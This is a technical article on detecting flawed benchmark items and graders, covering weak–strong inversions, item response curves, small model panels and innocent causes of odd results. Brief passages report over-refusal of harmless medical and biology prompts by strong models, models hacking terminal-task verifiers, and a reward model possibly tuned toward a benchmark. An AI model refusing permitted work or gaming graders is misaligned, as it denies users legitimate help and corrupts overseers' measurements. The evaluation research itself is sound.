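### How a bad grader reverses the order

The formula for the pass rate, s × a + (1 − s) × b, shows what it takes to produce an inversion. As before, s is the share of attempts that solve the task, a is the share of those solutions that the grader accepts, and b is the share of other attempts that it accepts. Rearranging gives

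pass rate = b + s × (a − b)

The stronger model has a higher s, so it can pass less often than the weaker one only if the grader accepts wrong work more often than correct work (b > a), or if a or b differs between the models.

A wrong answer key has the first effect. In one GSM8K question, a car bought for $20,000 in 2007 loses value at a constant rate of 21% a year, and the model must find its price in 2010. The answer key gives $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 three times. A model that takes 21% off the remaining value each year gets about $9,861 and fails. Some readers may think the question allows either method, but if weaker models choose simple subtraction more often, they will pass more often. The key matches a natural mistake, so b can be high while a is close to zero.

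A wrong key that matches no common mistake would usually fail almost every model, but in a multiple-choice test it can still produce an inversion, because weaker models may guess it. In one MMLU econometrics question, the answer marked correct is that a "parsimonious" model includes too many variables, which is the opposite of what the word means. A language model that knows the word will not choose that answer, but one that guesses among the four options will choose it a quarter of the time.

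In the second mechanism, a is lower for the stronger model. GSM8K's grader takes the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. On a question about the cost of popsicles and ice cream bars, it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices to the cent. It also fails a correct response that ends by restating a number from the question. If stronger models write more complete answers or copy the question's notation more carefully, they will lose more points. But the grader also rejected "10.00" from OLMo-7B, a small model, so this fault doesn't always hurt the strongest models most.

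Questions with missing information can produce the same result. Another MMLU econometrics question refers to "question 21", which the models never see, and asks what to conclude. One option is that there is not enough information to say. A careful model would choose that option and fail, because the key gives a definite conclusion.

In the third mechanism, the weaker model has a higher b because it takes a shortcut that the stronger one doesn't. Wang, Wu and colleagues, whose *MetaEval* measures how well benchmark questions separate models, also warn that weaker models may outperform stronger ones on poor questions through artifacts or shortcuts. A shortcut need not be deliberate. One AIR-Bench prompt tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype by asking, in heavy slang, for a character who is a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds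 and did better than those that understood it.

The table applies the formula to invented numbers for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Model | s | a | b | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key that matches a common mistake | Weak | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| | Strong | 90% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Grader that rejects fuller answers | Weak | 60% | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| | Strong | 95% | 50% | 0% | 48% |
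| Shortcut that only the weak model takes | Weak | 10% | 100% | 70% | 73% |
| | Strong | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The second inversion is small, so it would often not show up with only a few attempts per model. If the strong model used the rejected format a quarter of the time instead of half, its pass rate would be 71% and there would be no inversion, but the grader would still be rejecting correct answers.

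An inversion can also occur only at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues note that ambiguous questions can behave normally for weaker models and become noisy for stronger ones, which may find a second reading. Suppose a weak, a middle and a strong model pass a task 10%, 70% and 40% of the time, and their scores on other tasks are evenly spaced. The correlation between their pass rates and those scores is +0.5, so a search for negative correlations would miss the task. Plotting every model's pass rate is worthwhile, at least for tasks that the strongest model often fails.

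### A few models, many runs

Truong and colleagues found that their signals became more precise and less erratic on GSM8K as they added models, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It is easy to gather that many for short questions with public results, but someone checking a new training environment may have only three models and ten attempts from each.

With two models, the item-total correlation is always +1 or −1, unless their pass rates are equal, in which case it can't be computed. It shows which model did better but not by how much. With three models it's not much more informative. In task 4 from the first section, the weak, middle and strong models passed 7, 5 and 2 times in ten. If their scores on other tasks are again evenly spaced, the correlation between the three pass rates and the three scores is −0.99, which looks decisive. If the tester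 treats each of the 30 attempts as a separate row, the correlation is −0.41. Both numbers describe the same results, so a threshold that works for a table of pass rates can't be used for a table of single attempts.

Hardy and colleagues mention that the rows could be runs instead of models, but using runs makes it easy to overstate the evidence. A correlation of −0.41 or lower across 30 different models would occur only about 1% of the time if the task had nothing to do with ability. Thirty runs of three models contain much less information about the ranking, because there are still only three models to rank. If the order of the models on a task were random, it would be exactly reversed one time in 6 with three models, one in 24 with four and one in 120 with five. More runs make it more certain that the weak model passes this task more often, but they don't help rule out that this particular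 model happens to suit the task.

Repeated attempts also make correlations between pairs of tasks harder to interpret. When a model answers a benchmark once, its row records one pass through all the questions. When an agent attempts tasks A and B ten times each, nothing connects the third attempt at A with the third at B, so the pairing is arbitrary, and shuffling the attempts would change the correlation. The tester should first average each model's attempts at each task, but this leaves a table with three rows, too few for the tetrachoric correlation or the scalability coefficient to be very informative.

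Agent tasks are also often so hard that every model fails, as on the unsolved tasks in Terminal-Bench 3. The correlation is then undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

For a small panel, comparing a weak and a strong model directly with Fisher's exact test therefore works better than a correlation. The tester can increase the test's power by combining tasks that share a grading script. Suppose two models each make five attempts at each of 20 such tasks, and the weak model passes 50 of its 100 attempts while the strong one passes 30. The average gap per task is only one pass in five, too small to detect in a single task. Over all 20 tasks, luck would produce a gap this wide in the weak model's favour about 0.3% of the time. This is good evidence that something is wrong with the group, but not that the script is to blame, since the tasks may also share a subject that suits the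 weak model.

A tester who can afford 30 attempts per task could instead run 30 models once each. That would give a much better item-total correlation but only a rough estimate of any one model's pass rate. It would work only if the 30 models differed widely in strength and some of the weaker ones could pass. Public leaderboards have free results from many models, but the top entries are too close together, as Dong and colleagues found, so the tester would need to include much weaker entries, often from a year or two earlier.

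## Fitting an item response model to find bad tasks

An item response model gives each task a curve showing the chance of passing at every level of ability. In principle, the curve differs depending on whether strong models fail because the task is hard, because the grader rejects most correct work or because the answer key is wrong. A correlation can't separate these causes because it reduces the task's results to one number.

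### From one parameter to four

The Rasch model from the previous section describes a task by its difficulty alone. Textbooks write difficulty as b, which has nothing to do with the b in the pass-rate formula:

P = σ(θ − b)

Here P is the chance of passing, θ is again the model's ability, and σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The ability scale is arbitrary, so testers usually set the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A model passes half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On a task of difficulty 0, a model of ability 1 passes 73% of the time and a model of ability −1 passes 27%.

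These curves are all equally steep, but some tasks separate strong models from weak ones better than others. *Discrimination*, written a, sets the steepness:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, the two models in the example pass 88% and 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, they pass 62% and 38%. If a is negative, stronger models pass less often, and the item-total correlation is usually negative too.

Both curves start at zero for very weak models. On a multiple-choice question with four options, though, a model that knows nothing still passes a quarter of the time. A floor, c, allows for this:

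P = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

With c = 0.25 and a = 2, the model of ability −1 passes 34% of the time instead of 12%.

The last parameter is the *ceiling*, d, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model passes:

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

Educational testers added the ceiling because very able people sometimes make careless mistakes. In a benchmark, a low ceiling suggests that something other than a lack of ability is making the models fail.

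### What a bad grader does to the curve

This formula has the same shape as the earlier one for pass rates. If σ(a(θ − b)) is the share of a model's attempts that solve the task, then c is the share of incorrect attempts that the grader accepts, and d is the share of correct attempts that it accepts. A lax grader therefore raises the floor, c, and a strict grader lowers the ceiling, d. A wrong answer key that matches a common mistake puts d below c, so the pass rate falls as θ rises. This reading of c and d holds only if the grader's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect attempts are the same for every model.

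The table applies this to an invented task with a = 2 and b = 0.

| Grader | Floor c | Ceiling d | Pass rate at ability −1 | Pass rate at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 1 | 12% | 88% |
| Strict: accepts one correct solution in five | 0 | 0.2 | 2% | 18% |
| Lax: accepts half of all wrong work | 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 94% |
| Wrong key that half of all wrong answers match | 0.5 | 0 | 44% | 6% |

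Only the wrong key is easy to recognise from two models. The strict grader's pass rates of 2% and 18% also fit a curve that has no floor or ceiling, a difficulty of 2.4 and a discrimination of 1.1, which describes a hard task with a sound grader. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a model strong enough to reveal the strict grader's ceiling. A model of ability 3 or so would pass the hard task about 65% of the time and the strictly graded one only 20% of the time. Similarly, the lax grader's results look like those of an easy task unless the panel includes a very weak model, whose pass rate would reveal the floor.

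In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues treated the ceiling as a feasibility score and filtered out questions that could not be solved, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) reports that Rodriguez and colleagues also showed that item response theory can find annotation errors.

### Forcing the ceiling up and then down

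Land and Bikel, who work at the AI company Writer, developed a test for a simpler question than how high the ceiling is. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026 on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In four of them, a model picks the best of two or four responses to a prompt. The other three are multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics. All seven are graded with an answer key, so the results are evidence about wrong keys but provide little evidence about faulty test suites.

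They first estimated the models' abilities using only the 16,300 items whose results had a correlation above 0.2 with the models' average scores on the rest of the same subset, so that bad items could not distort the scale. For this stage they also simplified the curve by fixing the floor at the chance of guessing right, fixing the ceiling at 1 and using one discrimination value for each subset.

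They then held the abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to every item, including the ones they had left out. Letting all four parameters vary did not give a useful ranking. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, which left many items tied at both ends of the ranking. The fitting program also sometimes stopped at a poor solution. On one item with a wrong label, it settled on a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although a curve that falls with ability fits the results better.

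So they fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. A curve with a ceiling of 1 can only rise or stay flat, and one with a ceiling of 0 can only fall or stay flat. For each curve they calculated the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to what each model actually did, averaged over the models. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a coin toss scores −0.69. The item's score is

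Δ = log-likelihood with ceiling 0 − log-likelihood with ceiling 1

A positive Δ means that a falling curve explains the results better, so the item goes on the list for review.

Suppose six models have abilities from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.6, and the three weakest pass a task while the three strongest fail it. With the discrimination held at 2, the best-fitting falling curve has a floor of 1, a ceiling of 0 and a difficulty of 0.

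| Ability | Result | Chance of passing on the falling curve | Logarithm of the probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | pass | 95% | −0.05 |
| −0.9 | pass | 86% | −0.15 |
| −0.3 | pass | 65% | −0.44 |
| 0.3 | fail | 35% | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | fail | 14% | −0.15 |
| 1.5 | fail | 5% | −0.05 |

The average is −0.21. The best-fitting rising curve has a floor of 0.5 and a difficulty far above all six models, so it is practically flat at 50% and scores −0.69. Δ is therefore about +0.48. If the three strongest models had passed instead, Δ would be −0.48.

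Six results are still weak evidence. If passing had nothing to do with ability, the three passes would land on the three weakest models one time in 20. If the weakest, second-weakest and fourth-weakest models pass, as on task D in the earlier example, Δ is still +0.28, and a pattern at least this inverted would occur by chance one time in ten. Δ also depends on the discrimination. Land and Bikel allow values up to 15, and six results can't rule out a curve that steep. At 15, the falling curve fits the first pattern almost perfectly, which raises Δ to +0.69.

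The test detects only falling curves, so it misses the other faults in the earlier table. Stronger models still pass more often than weaker ones under both the lax grader and the strict grader that accepts one correct solution in five, and Δ is negative for both.

### How many flagged items were bad

Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they fitted. To check the flags, they needed a verdict on every item. Reading about 20,000 by hand was impractical, so they used GPT-5.4. It saw each item with up to three strong models' arguments for the official answer and up to three for the leading alternative, and classed the label as correct, wrong or subjective (either answer was defensible).

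The table compares the forced-ceiling test with other ways of ranking the same items. The first two results columns leave out the subjective items, and the last counts them as bad.

| Ranking method | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 200 | Wrong or subjective labels in the top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling test | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| How often the ten strongest models disagree with the label | 89% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
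| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% | 67.2% |
| Low ceiling when all four parameters vary | 95% | 87% | 73.8% |
| Low discrimination in a two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| How often all models disagree with the label | 80% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

The simple rule in the second row does almost as well as the fitted curves, at 91.5% against 95% in the top 200, a difference of seven items. Anyone with results from ten strong models could get most of the benefit by listing the items on which those models usually disagree with the answer key. The curves should help more on difficult tasks, where strong models often fail even when the grader is correct. The simple rule can't distinguish those failures from ones caused by a wrong key. The forced-ceiling test, by contrast, did not flag a hard MATH item with a correct label, because the rising curve fitted it better.

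GPT-5.4 also marked about 3% of the unflagged items as having a wrong or subjective label. That is roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones, so the test found a little over half of the items that GPT-5.4 marked as bad.

GPT-5.4's verdicts aren't independent of the test. An item gets a high Δ when strong models reject its label, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model that gave its verdicts after reading strong models' arguments. Dropping it from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out an error shared by the whole panel. Land and Bikel also read every item with Δ above 0.05, except those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes upheld labels they would have called subjective.

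They could not judge the GPQA questions without specialist knowledge, so they counted all 165 as correct. The test flagged six of them (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of questions overall. On these questions, weaker models answer almost at random while stronger ones agree on a plausible wrong option. A good expert-written question is supposed to have this effect, but a wrong answer key produces the same pattern. If the GPQA keys are all right, a flag on a carefully written benchmark means much less than the 81% suggests, because there are few bad questions to find.

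Before fitting the model, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every model gave the same answer (not counting reward models, which score responses instead of writing them). A curve can't be fitted usefully to results that don't vary. On most of these items every model matched the label, and any wrong label that all the models agreed with would be among them. On 27, every model disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel read these by hand and found 22 wrong labels and 5 matters of taste. Unanimous failure was therefore a strong warning sign here, as it was on SWE-bench Verified, and a tester should keep such items for a separate check.

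### Where the wrong labels came from

Several of the wrong labels came from faults in another grader. RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge responses, used unit tests to decide which of two programs was correct. One task asks for a JavaScript function that returns the counts of even and odd palindromes. The program labelled correct ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which returns only the second count. The tests missed this, so the benchmark rewards a model for preferring the broken program. Stronger models tended to notice the bug, and Δ was 0.385.

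JudgeBench copied another wrong answer key from MMLU-Pro. The physics question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its path, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. The key changed to 198.7 when MMLU-Pro converted the question to ten options. JudgeBench therefore marks a response that ends in 198.7 as better than one that ends in 202.7, although both are wrong.

The largest group of flagged items came from the way RM-Bench builds its hard chat items. To check whether judging models weigh style more heavily than substance, each item pairs a very short version of a correct response with a long version of a response that contains a planted error. Sometimes the short version no longer answers the question. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the "correct" response only restates the request in a sentence. The test flagged 112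 of the 349 hard chat items it covered, or 32%.

Mistakes like these also make it possible to check the models. A model that wasn't trained on a benchmark or tuned towards it should often disagree with the benchmark's wrong labels, and better models should disagree more often. Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which developers use as graders in training. On flagged items from the preference benchmarks, one of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. It also ranks high on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may have included benchmark items. They may also have tuned it towards the benchmark. The results can't distinguish these explanations, and the training data isn't public.

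A model like this is a poor reference because its leaderboard score overstates its strength and its passes on wrong keys make those keys look correct. One such model among 114 has little effect, but one in a panel of five could hide an inversion.

### Flaws that look like good questions

Not every flaw in a question lowers its discrimination, the parameter testers would most naturally use to spot a bad one. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for three kinds of flaw in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It counted a question as contaminated if it appears online, and as having a shortcut if a cue in the answer options lets a model pick the right one without knowing the question. It checked for writing errors using 19 rules from educational testing, such as avoiding ambiguous wording. It then fitted an item response model to the answers of ten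 models and compared flawed questions with the rest.

| Flaw | Average discrimination of questions with the flaw | Average discrimination of questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question appears online | 1.324 | 1.273 |
| Shortcut in the options | 1.253 | 1.284 |
| Two or more writing errors | 1.271 | 1.330 |

The paper concludes that contaminated questions discriminate less, and that questions with shortcuts or writing errors discriminate more. The averages in its table, reproduced here, show the opposite for all three flaws. The text may have the sign of the differences reversed. Whether the text or the table is right, at least one kind of flawed question appears to discriminate better than sound questions. If the table is right, that kind is the contaminated questions, which would make sense if stronger models were also trained on more of the internet.

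All three gaps are under 5%, so they are weak evidence in either direction. The flaw labels are noisy, since the judging models agreed with human annotators on about 71% of the contamination cases and 82% of the others. Also, 83% of the questions broke two of the 19 rules, which is a much milder fault than a wrong answer key. Discarding the questions with the lowest discrimination would remove few of these flaws and might raise the share of contaminated questions.

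### How many models a fit needs

Land and Bikel repeated their test with smaller panels. They thinned the panel evenly, so that just seven models still covered the full range of ability. The table shows the share of wrong labels in the top 100 items, again excluding subjective ones.

| Models in the panel | Forced-ceiling test | Disagreement among the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
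| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models the curves have no real advantage over the simple rule, and with seven the simple rule does better. At that size it just counts how many models reject the label. The comparison slightly favours the simple rule, because Land and Bikel took the ranking of the models from the full panel. A success rate of 71% is still roughly ten times the share of bad items in the whole collection, but it covers only the 100 most suspicious of about 19,000 items. A panel of seven can evidently produce a short list from a huge collection, which is much easier than judging each task.

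As with correlations, running each model more times doesn't make up for having too few models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that how precisely a task's parameters can be estimated depends mainly on how many different models attempted it.

Five models are too few to estimate four parameters for each task. If each model tries a task once, there are only 32 possible sets of results, so the results can sort 10,000 tasks into at most 32 groups. If each model tries a task ten times, the tester has five pass rates for estimating the four parameters, which leaves one degree of freedom for checking whether the curve fits.

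Suppose five models with abilities −1.5, −0.75, 0, 0.75 and 1.5 each attempt a task ten times, and the task has discrimination a = 2, difficulty b = 0, floor c = 0.1 and ceiling d = 0.9. Even if the abilities are known exactly, the usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of 0.21 for the ceiling and 2.1 for the discrimination. An estimated ceiling of 0.9 would then be compatible with a true value of 0.5, which would mean that the grader rejects half of all correct work. The discrimination estimate is almost worthless because its standard error is about as large as the true value. Reducing the ceiling's standard error to 0.05 would take about 180 attempts per model.

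The same approximation gives the ceiling a standard error of about 0.2 even with 114 models spread evenly over that range and one attempt each. This helps explain why Land and Bikel learned more from whether the curve rises or falls than from the estimated ceiling. Their panel is also effectively smaller than 114, because models from one family make similar mistakes. They reduced this problem by leaving out models whose results nearly matched another's.

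In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted four parameters for each of 41,871 questions despite having only 12 models, using neural networks that share weights across all the questions. Their method predicted 80% of held-out results correctly, against about 72% for standard ways of fitting the same formula. When they refitted it on random subsets of the questions, the new ceilings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the originals. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the check doesn't show what ceilings 12 other models would have given. A question that happens to suit one strong model would get the same misleading ceiling each time.

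### What a small panel can support

A tester with five models can still fit an item response curve by estimating fewer parameters. The tester can estimate each model's ability from other tasks, where the model has hundreds or thousands of results, and keep it fixed while fitting new tasks. This assumes that one number sums up a model's strength, which is doubtful for specialised models.

The tester can also fix parameters that are roughly known. A coding task has a floor near zero if its grader is sound, and a question with four options has a floor near 0.25. The tester can set the discrimination to the average for similar tasks, as in the first stage of Land and Bikel's method. In the example with five models, fixing the floor and the discrimination reduces the standard error of the ceiling from 0.21 to 0.12. However, a wrong assumption can look like a fault in the task. If the grader is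 lax and the tester has fixed the floor at zero, the extra passes will make the task look easy.

The simplest useful comparison is between a falling curve and a flat one. Task 4 in the first section had 7, 5 and 2 passes in ten attempts for the weak, middle and strong models, which we place at abilities −1, 0 and 1. A flat line at the overall pass rate of 47% has a total log-likelihood of −20.7, and the best falling curve, with a discrimination of 1.1, has −18.1. The results are about 14 times as probable under the falling curve, which is a reasonable basis for reading the attempts. The ratio exaggerates the evidence a little, because the best falling curve always fits at least as well as a flat one. Among thousands of sound tasks, some will reach a ratio of 14 by luck.

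Pooling tasks helps when many of them share a grading script. The script's requirements, such as a single output format, should affect all the tasks in a similar way, so the tester can give them a common discrimination, floor and ceiling and estimate a separate difficulty for each. With 20 tasks like the one in the example, the standard error of the shared ceiling falls from 0.21 to about 0.05, which is precise enough to find a script that rejects a quarter of all correct work. Pooling won't find one bad task among 19 good ones, because that task would hardly change the shared ceiling.

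Partial scores can also add information. In a two-parameter model, each model's results on a task contribute

Y·η − W·log(1 + e^η)

to the log-likelihood, where η = a(θ − b), W is the number of attempts and Y is the number of passes. Nothing in the formula requires Y to be a whole number. Takayama and Shimizu exploit this by adding up the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which is more informative than a bare pass or fail. In their simulations, adding models with such probabilities improved the estimates of the tasks' parameters more efficiently than adding models with only passes and fails. When they added pass-or-fail results to a sample that was already precise, the estimates could even get worse, because every result counted equally however noisy it was.

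The same formula would also work for partial credit, such as the share of tests that a program passes, but only if the average score follows the same curve as the pass rate. The score won't follow that curve if the grader gives points for a constant answer, like the grader that scored a graphics driver about 0.6 even though it rejected every program. The tester should measure the score for a constant answer before using partial credit.

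## Ruling out other explanations and deciding what to do with a flagged task

Any method of flagging tasks will flag some sound ones. How often a flag is right depends on how many tasks in the collection are flawed and on how often sound tasks produce an odd profile too. Suppose 5% of 10,000 tasks are flawed, and half of the flawed ones show an inversion. That gives 250 correct flags. If sound tasks invert by chance 0.6% of the time, the other 9,500 tasks add 57 false flags, and about four flags in five are right. If sound tasks invert 17% of the time, there are 1,615 false flags, and only about one flag in seven is right. In general,

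share of flags that are right = f × h / (f × h + (1 − f) × c)

where f is the share of tasks that are flawed, h is the share of flawed tasks that show an inversion, and c is the share of sound tasks that do.

The two chance rates come from the earlier calculation, which used five attempts per model and true pass rates of either 20% and 80% or 40% and 60%. The table adds two variations.

| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
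|---|---|---|---|
| Models far apart (20% and 80%) | 250 | 57 | 81% |
| The same, but another 2% of sound tasks invert for a lasting reason | 250 | 247 | 50% |
| Models closer together (40% and 60%) | 250 | 1,615 | 13% |
| The same, after 20 fresh attempts per model at each flagged task | about 250 | 114 | 69% |

Fresh attempts remove most of the false flags that come from luck, but they don't remove the lasting ones in the second row, which need other tests.

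Five per cent is an invented figure, and the real share depends on what counts as a flaw. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, models hacked 409 of 1,860 terminal tasks (22%). All of those could count as flawed, but few would show an inversion in ordinary attempts, and a high rate of flaws doesn't make the flags reliable if the flaws seldom cause inversions. If 22% of tasks were flawed and only one in twenty of those showed an inversion, 70% of flags would be right with the models far apart and 8% with the models closer together.

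### Six innocent causes

| Innocent cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Luck | Run fresh attempts and judge the task on those |
| The task needs a different skill from the tasks used to rank the models | Rank the models again on tasks that need the same skill |
| The weaker model specialises in this kind of task | Add another weak model from a different developer |
| The stronger model refuses the task | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
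| A time or token limit cuts off the stronger model's longer attempts | Raise the limit and rerun those attempts |
| The weaker model's training data included the solution | Change the names or numbers in the task and rerun |

A task can be flagged for several reasons at once, and a flawed grader can occur together with any of the others. For instance, a refusal by the strong model doesn't show that the weak model's passes were correct.

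### How much luck there is in one task

A model's score on a whole benchmark is much steadier than its result on any one task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, reports three rounds of eight agents on every task. An agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points between rounds, but its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. A tester can therefore know the order of the panel fairly well and still see odd results on many tasks.

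Other studies found even more variation on individual tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran nine combinations of model and agent software three times on 65 tasks. Depending on the combination, 23% to 51% of the tasks had a zero score in one run and a positive score in another. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on 108 tasks from professional work. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

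Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, doesn't stop scores from varying between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores still had a standard deviation above 1.5 points at that setting. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of 2 points on that benchmark takes about nine runs, and a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Each of those runs covers all 500 tasks, so a handful of runs on one task can reveal only very large gaps.

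Some of the variation may come from the grader. Sediqin and colleagues reran each benchmark's grader on the agents' existing output and found that some recorded passes now scored zero. This check needs no new model runs, so it makes sense to do it before paying for more attempts.

Fisher's exact test can judge whether an inversion between two models is luck. For a longer panel, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, test the whole profile at once. They find the closest profile that never falls, by averaging neighbouring models that are out of order. Suppose a weak, a middle and a strong model pass a task 1, 7 and 4 times in ten, which is the kind of inversion at the top that a correlation misses. The closest profile that never falls is 1, 5.5 and 5.5. The test compares how well the two profiles explain the results:

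D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the actual pass rates − log-likelihood of the non-falling ones)

Here D is 1.8. If the three models were equally good at the task, luck would produce a D at least this large about 22% of the time, by the usual large-sample approximation. If the pass rates stayed the same, this would fall to 8% with 20 attempts per model and about 1% with 40.

Hu and colleagues applied the test to six benchmarks with 20 answers per model, using three panels of six models each. They flagged a question if chance alone would produce its profile no more than 5% of the time. If every question were sound and the models' order were right, at most about 5% of questions should be flagged.

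| Benchmark | Flagged with Qwen2.5 models | Flagged with Qwen3 models | Flagged with models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 4% | 9% | 28% |
| GPQA | 48% | 56% | 58% |

All three panels used the same GSM8K questions and answer keys, yet the mixed panel flagged seven times as many questions as the Qwen2.5 panel. Most of the extra flags probably come from differences between the models. A panel of models from several developers guards against mistakes that one developer's models share, but it also brings in more specialised models, so its flags need more checking.

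Experts wrote the GPQA questions, so it is unlikely that half of them are broken. The tempting wrong options that Land and Bikel noticed in them would also produce inversions. But Hu and colleagues reviewed flagged questions and found real faults, including duplicate options, wrong reference answers and an error in their own program for preparing the MATH answers. They present only one case per benchmark, so the review doesn't show how often the flags were right.

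Removing models changed the flagging decisions more than removing attempts did. When the researchers kept 15 of the 20 attempts per model, 90% to 98% of the decisions stayed the same. When they kept three of the six Qwen3 models, including the weakest and the strongest, 66% to 95% stayed the same.

### Refusals, limits and memory

A strong model can fail an easy task by declining to do it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Claude Fable 5 with three other models on medical benchmarks. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions and ranked last of the four when refusals were counted as wrong. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, while the other models scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on the full set.

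Of Fable 5's 258 misses, 215 were on questions that all three other models got right. Someone who used Fable 5 as the strongest model in this panel would therefore see an odd pattern of passes and failures on about 17% of the questions, and the grader would not be the cause in most of these cases. Rerunning the model would help little if it refuses the same questions each time.

Refusals are also common outside medical exams. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused harmless biology research prompts in 20% of trials. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless prompts and 52% of the borderline ones, so a tester can't predict refusals just from how risky a task looks.

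It makes sense to leave refusals out of the pass rate and report them next to it. Leaving them out can inflate the score of a model that declines questions it would have got wrong. This is unlikely to explain the MedQA result, because the other models answered nearly all the disputed questions correctly. If the strongest model refuses most of its attempts at a task, another strong model has to take its place.

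Attempts that stop at a time or token limit also need to be counted separately. Rerunning only those attempts under a larger limit takes less compute than rerunning the whole panel. If the strong model then passes, the limit caused the inversion. The tester still has to decide whether the limit is part of the task, as it would be for a program that must finish within a minute.

Contamination of a weak model is harder to rule out. If the model has memorised the solution, it should do much worse when the names or numbers in the task change, while the rest of the panel should do about as well as before. The changed task needs a new reference answer, and a mistake in that answer would create a new flaw. A second weak model that did not train on the same data is a useful comparison, though developers seldom publish enough about their training data to confirm that it differs.

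### The study of short answers

The wording of the prompt can favour small models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion, getting 66.1% right compared with 41.5%.

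Hakim chose the 115 problems from the same runs he used to compare the two groups. A problem qualified if the small models' average accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher, so the small models would lead on all 115 even if the difference were only luck. Suppose both groups were equally good, with each model having a 60% chance of solving each problem. With the ten small and eleven large models Hakim says he used, the problems that passed the filter would show an average gap of roughly 20 points. His list includes only four models with 70 billion parameters or more, and with four large models the gap would be about 28 points. He reports no repeated runs and no second set of problems, so the 24.6-point gap doesn't show how much better the small models are on these problems.

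His second experiment is more informative. He gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models under three sets of instructions. One was the original prompt, another asked for a short answer (such as a solution in under 50 words for mathematics), and the last asked for the answer alone.

| Instruction | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
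| Short answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The effect differed between benchmarks. On GSM8K, short answers turned a 13.1-point lead for the small models into a 7.7-point lead for the large ones. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, a 27.3-point lead for the small models became a 15.9-point lead for the large ones. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap stayed at about 24 points.

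Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much and make mistakes in the process. But part of the improvement probably came from how he picked the problems. He chose ones that the large models had failed under one prompt, so almost any change of prompt would have let some of the models pass. The experiment didn't include a reworded prompt with no length limit, which would have measured this effect. Hakim also calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because he chose the large models partly for their tendency to write too much. One of the four large models has 32 billion parameters and so doesn't meet his own definition of large.

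The inversion could also come from the grader. For GSM8K, Hakim's program looked for a number after phrases such as "answer is" or after an equals sign. A longer solution contains more such numbers, so the program may pick up an intermediate result. He checked 200 random responses, and the program had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. But the wrong extractions would be concentrated among the problems that large models seemed to fail, so a random sample is weak evidence about those 115.

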